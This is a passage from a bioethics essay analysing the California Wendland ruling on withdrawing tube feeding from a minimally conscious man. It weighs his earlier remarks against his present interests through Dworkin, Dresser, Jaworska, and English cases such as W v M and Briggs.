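Werdegar relied mainly on *Martin* for support from outside California. Her summary mentions the films but omits the conversation before Mary's surgery, so Michael's remarks sound more casual than they were. The two men's conditions also differed. Mallett noted in a footnote that, by all accounts, Michael was not in any pain that would outweigh his enjoyment of life, while the evidence about Robert was much bleaker. A court could reasonably have kept Michael alive and still wondered whether it should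 do the same for Robert.

### Does the remark have to fit the condition?

Judges in these cases must decide how sure they are that the patient said something and, separately, how well it covers what later happened to him. These two questions are easy to confuse. In *Martin*, hardly anyone doubted Mary's honesty, but she lost because the court did not think Michael's words fitted his condition closely enough.

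This requirement can defeat a family's case even without a high standard of proof. As Werdegar recounts, the Wisconsin court in *Matter of Edna M.F.* (1997) required a clear statement proved only by a preponderance of the evidence. It refused to let a woman with Alzheimer's disease die on the basis of her remark that she would rather die of cancer than lose her mind. New Jersey's *Matter of Conroy* (1985) required clear evidence of what the particular patient would have chosen, and held that an elderly woman's lifelong dislike of doctors and hospitals was not enough.

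A court has good reason to ask for some match between what a patient said and the condition he is now in. Someone who says he would not want to live in a coma has not said what he would want if he could recognise his nurses. Awareness might make such a life worth having to him, or it might make it worse. McNatt was right to hesitate to rely on the word "vegetable" alone.

But he also complained that neither of Robert's conversations gave an exact "on all-fours" description of his later condition, and the Supreme Court agreed. Nelson objects that almost no family could meet this demand, because nobody can predict the future. Nelson exaggerates slightly, since the court did not explicitly require an exact match in every future case. Still, the justices held it against Rose that Robert had never described his precise condition, and few people could have. The term "minimally conscious state"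 did not exist when he talked to his family.

A fairer test would be whether the patient had suffered the losses he said he could not bear. People usually describe such losses in everyday terms rather than as diagnoses, saying they would not want to live if they could not talk, feed themselves or recognise their children. By Katie's account, Robert did the same, and most of the losses she listed had happened to him. It would still be fair to doubt whether one angry conversation, remembered by his daughter, expressed a settled view. But a court can weigh how seriously he meant it without requiring him to have foreseen his exact diagnosis.

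Werdegar answers that people who find the rule too strict can avoid it by leaving instructions or naming someone to decide for them. Most Americans have done neither. Brennan cited surveys from the 1980s in which between 9 and 23 per cent of Americans had left written instructions. Kuldeep Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Approximately One in Three US Adults Completes Any Type of Advance Directive*, pooled 150 studies covering nearly 800,000 people and found that 37 per cent had some kind of directive. That is an improvement, but nearly two-thirds of adults still had none.

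### Disabled lives and mixed motives

Not Dead Yet and ten other disability organisations, including the Brain Injury Association, joined a brief supporting Florence. The disability-rights case for a high standard starts from the claim that people without disabilities, including doctors and judges, tend to think life with a severe disability is worse than disabled people themselves find it. This case does not depend much on irreversibility. Missouri's judges had a related fear in *Cruzan*, where they refused to consider quality of life because they thought doing so might put people with all sorts of disabilities at risk.

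This seems to me a stronger defence of the ruling than the one the court gave.

It explains why a judge might err in the same direction on every estimate, setting *D* too low and both *K* and *p* too high. The estimate of *p* would be too high because relatives imagine how they would feel in the patient's place. A higher threshold crudely corrects for these errors. The argument for it is less persuasive when the patient's own words are clear, unless people's views change once they are disabled.

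The groups also worry that families can have mixed motives. Relatives may be exhausted, short of money, or unable to bear watching any longer. In *Cruzan*, the U.S. Supreme Court described such feelings as not "ignoble or unworthy, but not entirely disinterested, either". McNatt found that Rose had acted in good faith, but a rule has to cover other conservators too. Relatives can also have personal reasons to keep a patient alive, as when a mother enjoys her son's company, and the high standard does nothing to check those.

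Nelson thinks close relatives should presumptively decide, because they know the patient and care about him, and that doctors and nurses can catch the few who decide badly. *The Wendland Case* gives him some support by noting that almost all patients want their families to make these decisions. It also warns that extending the ruling to other patients could subject them to burdensome treatment that does little good and that they might not have wanted. But Nelson's safeguard did not work especially well in either man's case, since both ethics committees approved the wife's decision without speaking to the mother or sister. Brennan preferred an independent guardian who would look for evidence on all sides. Robert eventually had a lawyer in roughly that role, but only because Florence went to court.

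Relatives also often mispredict what patients would choose. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and their relatives or other surrogates tried to guess their answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Pope (2010), writing about disputes between families and hospitals, calls surrogates' performance "mediocre".

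The 68 per cent figure is an average over hypothetical questions, and a judge would also have the patient's actual remarks to go on, so it can't be used as the value of *p* in Robert's case. It does suggest that a wife's confidence should not settle the matter by itself. But in the same review, surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than the others, which is evidence against Werdegar's view that a chosen agent is more likely than a conservator to know the patient's mind. A patient may still care more about who decides than about whether she guesses right, and that is a good reason to respect his chosen agent's authority, but not to assume she is more accurate.

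### Patients who only seem unconscious

The ruling exempts patients in a coma or a persistent vegetative state, largely on the assumption that they cannot feel what is happening to them. Recent research makes that assumption less certain. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Yelena Bodien and colleagues (2024) studied 353 adults with brain injuries. The researchers asked patients to imagine, for example, playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and recorded their brain activity with scans or scalp electrodes. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60, or a quarter, had brain activity suggesting that they were following the instructions.

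Some of the 241 patients showed other slight signs of awareness, so they were not diagnosed as being in a coma or vegetative state. Only 38 per cent of the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands passed the test, so a patient who fails it may still be aware. Following an instruction for a few minutes also does not show that a patient understands his situation or could decide about his treatment.

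Even so, some patients exempt from the court's high standard of proof may be able to feel hunger and thirst, and some may have spent years wanting the treatment to stop. If the capacity to feel is the reason for that standard, doctors would have to look for hidden awareness before a conservator could rely on the exemption, and a negative result would not rule out awareness.

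## Should the man before the injury decide for the man after it?

Suppose Katie had a recording of her father, sober and calm, saying that he would not want to live if he could not talk, feed himself or provide for his family. Rose could then have proved his earlier wishes about as well as anyone can. She would still not have proved that the man in the hospital wanted to die, or that he had any wish on the subject. Better evidence from 1993 could show what Robert had wanted, but not whether those wishes should still decide his treatment.

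Werdegar moves between these questions without saying so. She defends the high standard of proof partly by the risk that a conservator will make a decision "with which the conservatee subjectively disagrees". That risk concerns present wishes, but she demands proof mainly of earlier ones. The recording would presumably satisfy her, though Robert might still disagree with it. She would also honour a formal directive, although the man who signed it could just as easily come to disagree with it and would feel the same hunger.

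A formal directive may be better evidence that someone made a decision. A person who signs one knows that others will act on it, while a man quarrelling with his brother may not be thinking about that. But a directive only makes it more certain what the person decided at the time.

Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, distinguishes two reasons for following a past decision. We might treat it as evidence of what the person wants now, and drop it when better evidence turns up. Or we might treat it as a decision he was entitled to make, which binds us unless he changed his mind while still competent. Werdegar seems to need both. She gives formal directives authority, but when she asks whether Robert would have refused treatment, she counts his failure to answer Kass's question about dying as evidence. His silence in 1997 is weak evidence of what he wanted in 1993. Section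 2355 doesn't help, because it refers to the conservatee's "other wishes" without saying when he must have had them.

The California Court of Appeal at least noticed that earlier and present wishes might conflict. The judges left open the case of a conservatee who objects to losing life-sustaining treatment. But they presumed in a footnote that his current objections would not usually control his care, because a court has already found that he cannot make the decision.

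### Dworkin's case for the earlier wishes

Dworkin, a legal philosopher, thought the earlier wishes should have authority. In his view, we let people make their own decisions so that they can shape their lives according to their own values. He rejected the explanation that people usually know best what is good for them, because we also let them act against what they themselves think is good for them, as when a smoker who wishes he didn't smoke lights another cigarette. Someone who cares about shaping his life according to his own values will also care how it ends, including any part of it he spends unable to decide.

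Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions. If the man is competent when he needs the blood and pleads for it, he has changed his mind and should get it. But if an accident has temporarily deranged him and he pleads for the blood in that state, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy, because he has lost the capacity to cancel his earlier decision and will be appalled when he recovers.

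But neither Robert nor a patient with advanced dementia will recover and be appalled. Dworkin anticipates this objection with another version of the case, in which the man is competent when he asks for the blood but will regret it tomorrow. We should still give it to him, so Dworkin concludes that regret can't be what matters. This shows that future regret isn't enough to override a competent request, but the earlier refusal might still lose its force if the man were never going to regret anything.

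In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin added an argument about the patient's own good:

1. People have *experiential interests* in how their lives feel, such as comfort and enjoyment.
2. They also have *critical interests* in things that make a life better or worse by their own standards, such as being a good parent or keeping their independence.
3. Events can damage critical interests without the person noticing.
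4. People with severe dementia can no longer form critical interests or judge what would serve them, but the ones they formed earlier remain theirs.
5. Respecting such a patient's autonomy and doing what is best for him overall can therefore both require us to follow his earlier wishes, even if he is content.

Dworkin's main example was Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described in a journal. She paged through mystery novels at random, painted much the same picture every time, and seemed very happy. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, years before, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. He thought they should follow it. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he considered it crueler to ignore her directive than to follow it.

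Some of what Robert said fits this argument well. He told Rose that he would not want his children to see him in her father's condition. A father can care how his children will remember him, and they will remember him that way whether or not he knows they are there, so his wish did not depend on a prediction that he would feel embarrassed. His wish to provide for his family is similar. Enjoying the outdoors is more of an experiential interest, and if Robert no longer missed it, the loss might not count for much. Talking and feeding himself could be either kind of interest, depending on whether he dreaded the frustration of losing these abilities or thought such dependence was no life for him.

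Even so, Dworkin supports Rose less than he first appears to. He limits the authority of earlier wishes to cases with evidence of an "actual past decision contemplating the circumstances the patient is now in". Evidence that refusing treatment would suit the patient's character is not enough. Katie's version of the conversation might pass this test, if her father meant it as a decision and not just as a reply to his interfering brother. The remark about vegetables probably would not. Remarks that fail the test still count as evidence of what was good for Robert, but someone has to weigh them against his comfort, his distress and whatever he still enjoyed.

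Dworkin also admits that we might be unable to refuse a patient who begs for his life, and that granting the plea might be the humane response. He insists only that this would violate the patient's autonomy and that we should acknowledge it.

### Dresser and Robertson's case for present interests

Rebecca Dresser and John Robertson, both law professors, argued in 1989 that treatment should serve the patient's present interests. According to Tiffany's *Care of the Dying* (2002), they accept judgements about quality of life so far as these match the patient's best interests. Their main reason is that severe brain damage changes what matters to a person. Privacy, work and the opinion of others may stop mattering to him, while warmth, pain and familiar faces matter more. Following an instruction that suited his old interests may therefore harm him now, and he is the one who bears the consequences.

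In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argued that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. By her reasoning, Margo should get antibiotics.

Dresser also doubts that earlier choices deserve the respect Dworkin gives them. At a meeting recorded in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Bioethical Issues of Aging II* (2004), she described a study of dialysis patients who wrote directives in case they developed advanced dementia. Researchers asked them how strictly doctors should follow the directives. About a third said strictly, a third wanted their families and doctors to have some leeway, and a third said doctors could ignore them completely. Other studies found that older people's treatment preferences change from year to year, often without their noticing.

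The drift matters less for Robert because he spoke five days before his accident. The dialysis study is more relevant, since nobody asked him how binding he meant his words to be. "Just let me go" might have meant "whatever happens" or "unless I seem all right".

Foster, a doctor on the council, replied that overriding a competent person's choice was an assault on her autonomy. He said that if his own children did it to him, he would want to send them a small bolt of lightning. Dresser did not reject directives altogether and had one herself, though with "a lot of question marks" in it.

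Her approach does not clearly favour Florence. Margo was happy, but according to most of the medical evidence, Robert was not. McNatt drew a similar contrast before he heard the witnesses, in a passage that the California Court of Appeal quotes. He wrote that it would be barbaric to bring about the death of someone "who still finds meaning and enjoyment in life", and equally cruel to force life on someone who faced only pain and would fervently want release.

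How far Dresser's approach would support Rose depends on what counts as a burden. In *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, Dresser (2004) describes a narrow version of the best interest standard that counts pain, distress or humiliation only if the patient feels them. On that version, Robert's pain and agitation count, but his children seeing him in this condition counts only if it bothers him. A wider version also considers what a reasonable person would care about, such as dignity. It comes closer to Robert's earlier values, but it could let doctors withhold treatment from contented patients whose lives look undignified to visitors.

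Dresser also cites the law professor Nancy Rhoden's test, under which a family's refusal of treatment is unreasonable if the patient can experience some of life's pleasures and his pain or limitations do not outweigh them. Robert enjoyed the taste of fruit. Nobody at the trial tried to weigh that pleasure against his pain and limitations, and probably no one could have done so with much confidence.

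The main difficulty for Dresser is that Robert could not report his interests, so someone had to infer them from his behaviour, and Rose and Florence reached opposite conclusions. Dresser repeats the complaint that substituted judgment lets relatives pass off their own values as the patient's, but relatives can do the same when they judge the patient's present interests.

### Was he still the same man?

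A more radical objection is that the injured Robert was a different person, so the earlier Robert had no more right to decide for him than a stranger would. Some philosophers think personal identity consists in psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. On this view, if an injury breaks enough of those links, the original person no longer exists. Dworkin concedes that if identity does not survive severe dementia, he would have to give up many of his conclusions.

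Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock replied in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that damage severe enough to end one person would rarely leave another in his place, and would more likely leave a living human being without the capacities that make someone a person. The earlier person could then keep some say over what happens to that body, much as people do over their remains, but with limits if the survivor could still suffer. The reply fits patients with almost no mental life better than it fits Robert, who could follow a two-step command and choose who bathed him.

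David DeGrazia rejects the psychological theory itself. He argues that each of us is essentially a living human organism, and that being a person is a phase of the organism's life, like adolescence. Robert was the same organism before and after the accident, so he was the same individual.

Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), ties identity to the continued existence of enough of the brain to support consciousness, a test Robert would also pass. But McMahan thinks identity is not all that matters. How much reason someone has to care about his own future also depends on how closely his present mind is connected with his future one, which can be a matter of degree. McMahan argues that a patient like Margo, who is only weakly connected to her own future, has a weaker interest in surviving into it, and that the values of her much longer earlier life may outweigh that interest. This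 is nearly the opposite of what the weakening connections might suggest, which is that earlier wishes lose force. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, pairs McMahan with Dworkin.

The identity objection goes too far in Robert's case. Taken literally, it would make Rose the widow of one man and the conservator of another, and Florence would have been visiting someone who was not her son. Nobody in the case believed that. Dresser and Robertson's argument doesn't require Robert to have become a different person either, because the same person's interests can change completely.

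### What his behaviour can support

Agnieszka Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, takes a position between Dworkin and Dresser. She argues that patients with dementia may retain both the capacity for critical interests and the capacity for autonomy. In her view, the test is whether they can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Someone who values his friendships thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about them, and may think less of himself for neglecting them, whereas someone who wants an ice cream need not mind if the craving passes. A patient can value things in this sense without remembering much of his life or seeing it as a whole, and other people can help him act on his values. If he still has values, they deserve respect in their own right, even if they conflict with what he wrote down years ago.

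Robert's refusals in therapy are good evidence of passing reactions, and his choosiness about who bathed him is some evidence of stable preferences. He may have been choosy out of trust or modesty, which would be close to valuing in Jaworska's sense, or only because he was used to certain people. According to Werdegar, Dr Sundance, the expert whom Robert's own lawyer retained, testified that Robert could respond to his surroundings but not interact with them in a more proactive way. That makes it less likely that his choosiness reflected something he valued, but doesn't rule it out.

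None of this amounts to a wish to live or to die. A man can refuse an exercise without wanting to die, and he can enjoy an orange without having any view about whether to go on living. A wish to go on living could revoke an earlier decision only if he had at least some idea of the alternative.

Robert's silence when Kass asked whether he wanted to die is even weaker evidence. Werdegar writes that he "declined" to answer, which assumes that he understood the question and chose not to respond. He may have, but he may also have been puzzled, tired, upset, or torn between two answers. Michael Martin, in the Michigan case, at least indicated "no" when asked a similar question. And if Robert's responses that day count as evidence, so should his indications that he was in pain and wanted to be left alone. Werdegar mentions his "facially plausible" answers only to make his silence look more significant.

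Dresser does not see Robert's lack of a wish as a problem, because he could have an interest in comfort without having any opinion about his treatment. But without a wish, nobody can say he had changed his mind.

### Healthy people's predictions

The best reason to distrust Robert's earlier remarks is that he had never lived with a severe disability. At a lecture reported in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser*, Dresser asked whether people writing directives can imagine what they would want once they no longer have their current concerns.

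People do seem to misjudge how they would feel if they became severely disabled. Most healthy people would expect to be miserable with locked-in syndrome, which leaves people conscious and able to think clearly but almost completely paralysed, often communicating by moving their eyes. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of people with the condition. Of the 65 patients whose answers the researchers could use, 47 rated themselves happy and 18 unhappy. Those who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier.

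The sample may well overstate how happy these patients are. The researchers sent the questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association, and only 91 replied. Depressed patients may be less likely to join an association or answer a long questionnaire, and patients who had already refused treatment and died could not answer. More than half of the respondents also said they would not want resuscitation if their hearts stopped, so even happy patients may not want every treatment.

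These patients also differed greatly from Robert. They could understand what had happened to them, build new routines and tell people what they wanted. Robert may have lost the abilities that people use to adapt. Or he may have lost the ability to compare his life with his old one, which might have spared him some grief. Dresser describes a proposal to base such judgements on what competent people who have lived through illness or injury would choose. That would correct for some of the ignorance of healthy people, but the people consulted, unlike Robert, would still be able to speak.

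Evidence that people adapt to disability counts most against predictions of misery. If Robert refused because he expected to be wretched, and he turned out not to be, his reason no longer applies. The evidence counts much less against his wish that his children not see him like that, because he could have been right about how he wanted them to remember him even if he was completely wrong about how he would feel.

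### Two English rulings

English judges have faced the same conflict under a clearer statute than California's. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone deciding for an incapacitated adult to consider his "past and present wishes and feelings" as part of his best interests, but it does not rank past wishes against present ones. A written, signed and witnessed refusal of life-sustaining treatment can bind doctors, but informal remarks are only a factor to weigh.

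In *W v M* (2011), encephalitis had left a woman minimally conscious. Her family asked the court to let her tube feeding stop, and they remembered her saying she would not want to live dependent on others. Mr Justice Baker refused. He gave her remarks little weight because she had not been considering whether to withdraw food and water from someone in her condition. He gave great weight to preserving life and found that her life included some positive experiences.

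*Briggs v Briggs* (2016) concerned Paul Briggs, a police officer who suffered a severe brain injury in a motorcycle collision. He too was minimally conscious and had left no binding refusal. His wife and family said that he would not have wanted to continue, while his treating doctors favoured more treatment and rehabilitation. Mr Justice Charles ruled that tube feeding was not in his best interests. He held that if a court can establish with sufficient certainty what the patient would have decided, that decision should generally prevail over the strong presumption in favour of life.

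The two patients differed, as did the evidence about them, but the law had also changed. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court had said that judges should consider best interests from the patient's own point of view, which made it harder to set aside a patient's remarks merely because they were imprecise. Baker treats informal remarks much as Werdegar does, while Charles is closer to Dworkin. Rose would have had a better chance under Charles's approach, though she would still have had to persuade him that she knew what Robert would have chosen.

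### Four possible cases

The positions differ most clearly when the formality of the earlier refusal and the patient's present signs vary separately. In the table, a "sign of wanting to live" means a fairly clear and repeated one, such as consistently indicating that he wants to go on. Robert's case is an informal refusal with no such sign. Entries marked "inferred" go beyond what the court or the writer said.

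The court's view is hardest to determine for a patient who signed a refusal of treatment and now seems to want to live. Werdegar exempted formal instructions from her rule, which suggests that doctors should follow them. But she noted that California law lets patients revoke an agent's authority or override the agent's instructions, and did not say whether a patient who had lost capacity could still do so.

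| Earlier refusal | Present sign of wanting to live | California Supreme Court (Werdegar) | Dworkin | Dresser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal | None | Follow the refusal | Follow the refusal | Follow it if continued life offers him little benefit now (inferred) |
| Formal | Yes | Probably follow the refusal (inferred) | Autonomy requires following it, though compassion may justify treating him | Treat him if he can still enjoy his life |
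| Informal | None | Continue treatment unless there is clear and convincing evidence of his wishes or best interest | Follow it if it was a real decision about such a condition; otherwise weigh it as evidence of his critical interests (inferred) | Weigh the benefits and burdens he experiences now (inferred) |
| Informal | Yes | Continue treatment, since the sign would count against the conservator (inferred) | A real decision still binds; otherwise weigh his present enjoyment against his critical interests (inferred) | Treat him unless the burdens are severe (inferred) |
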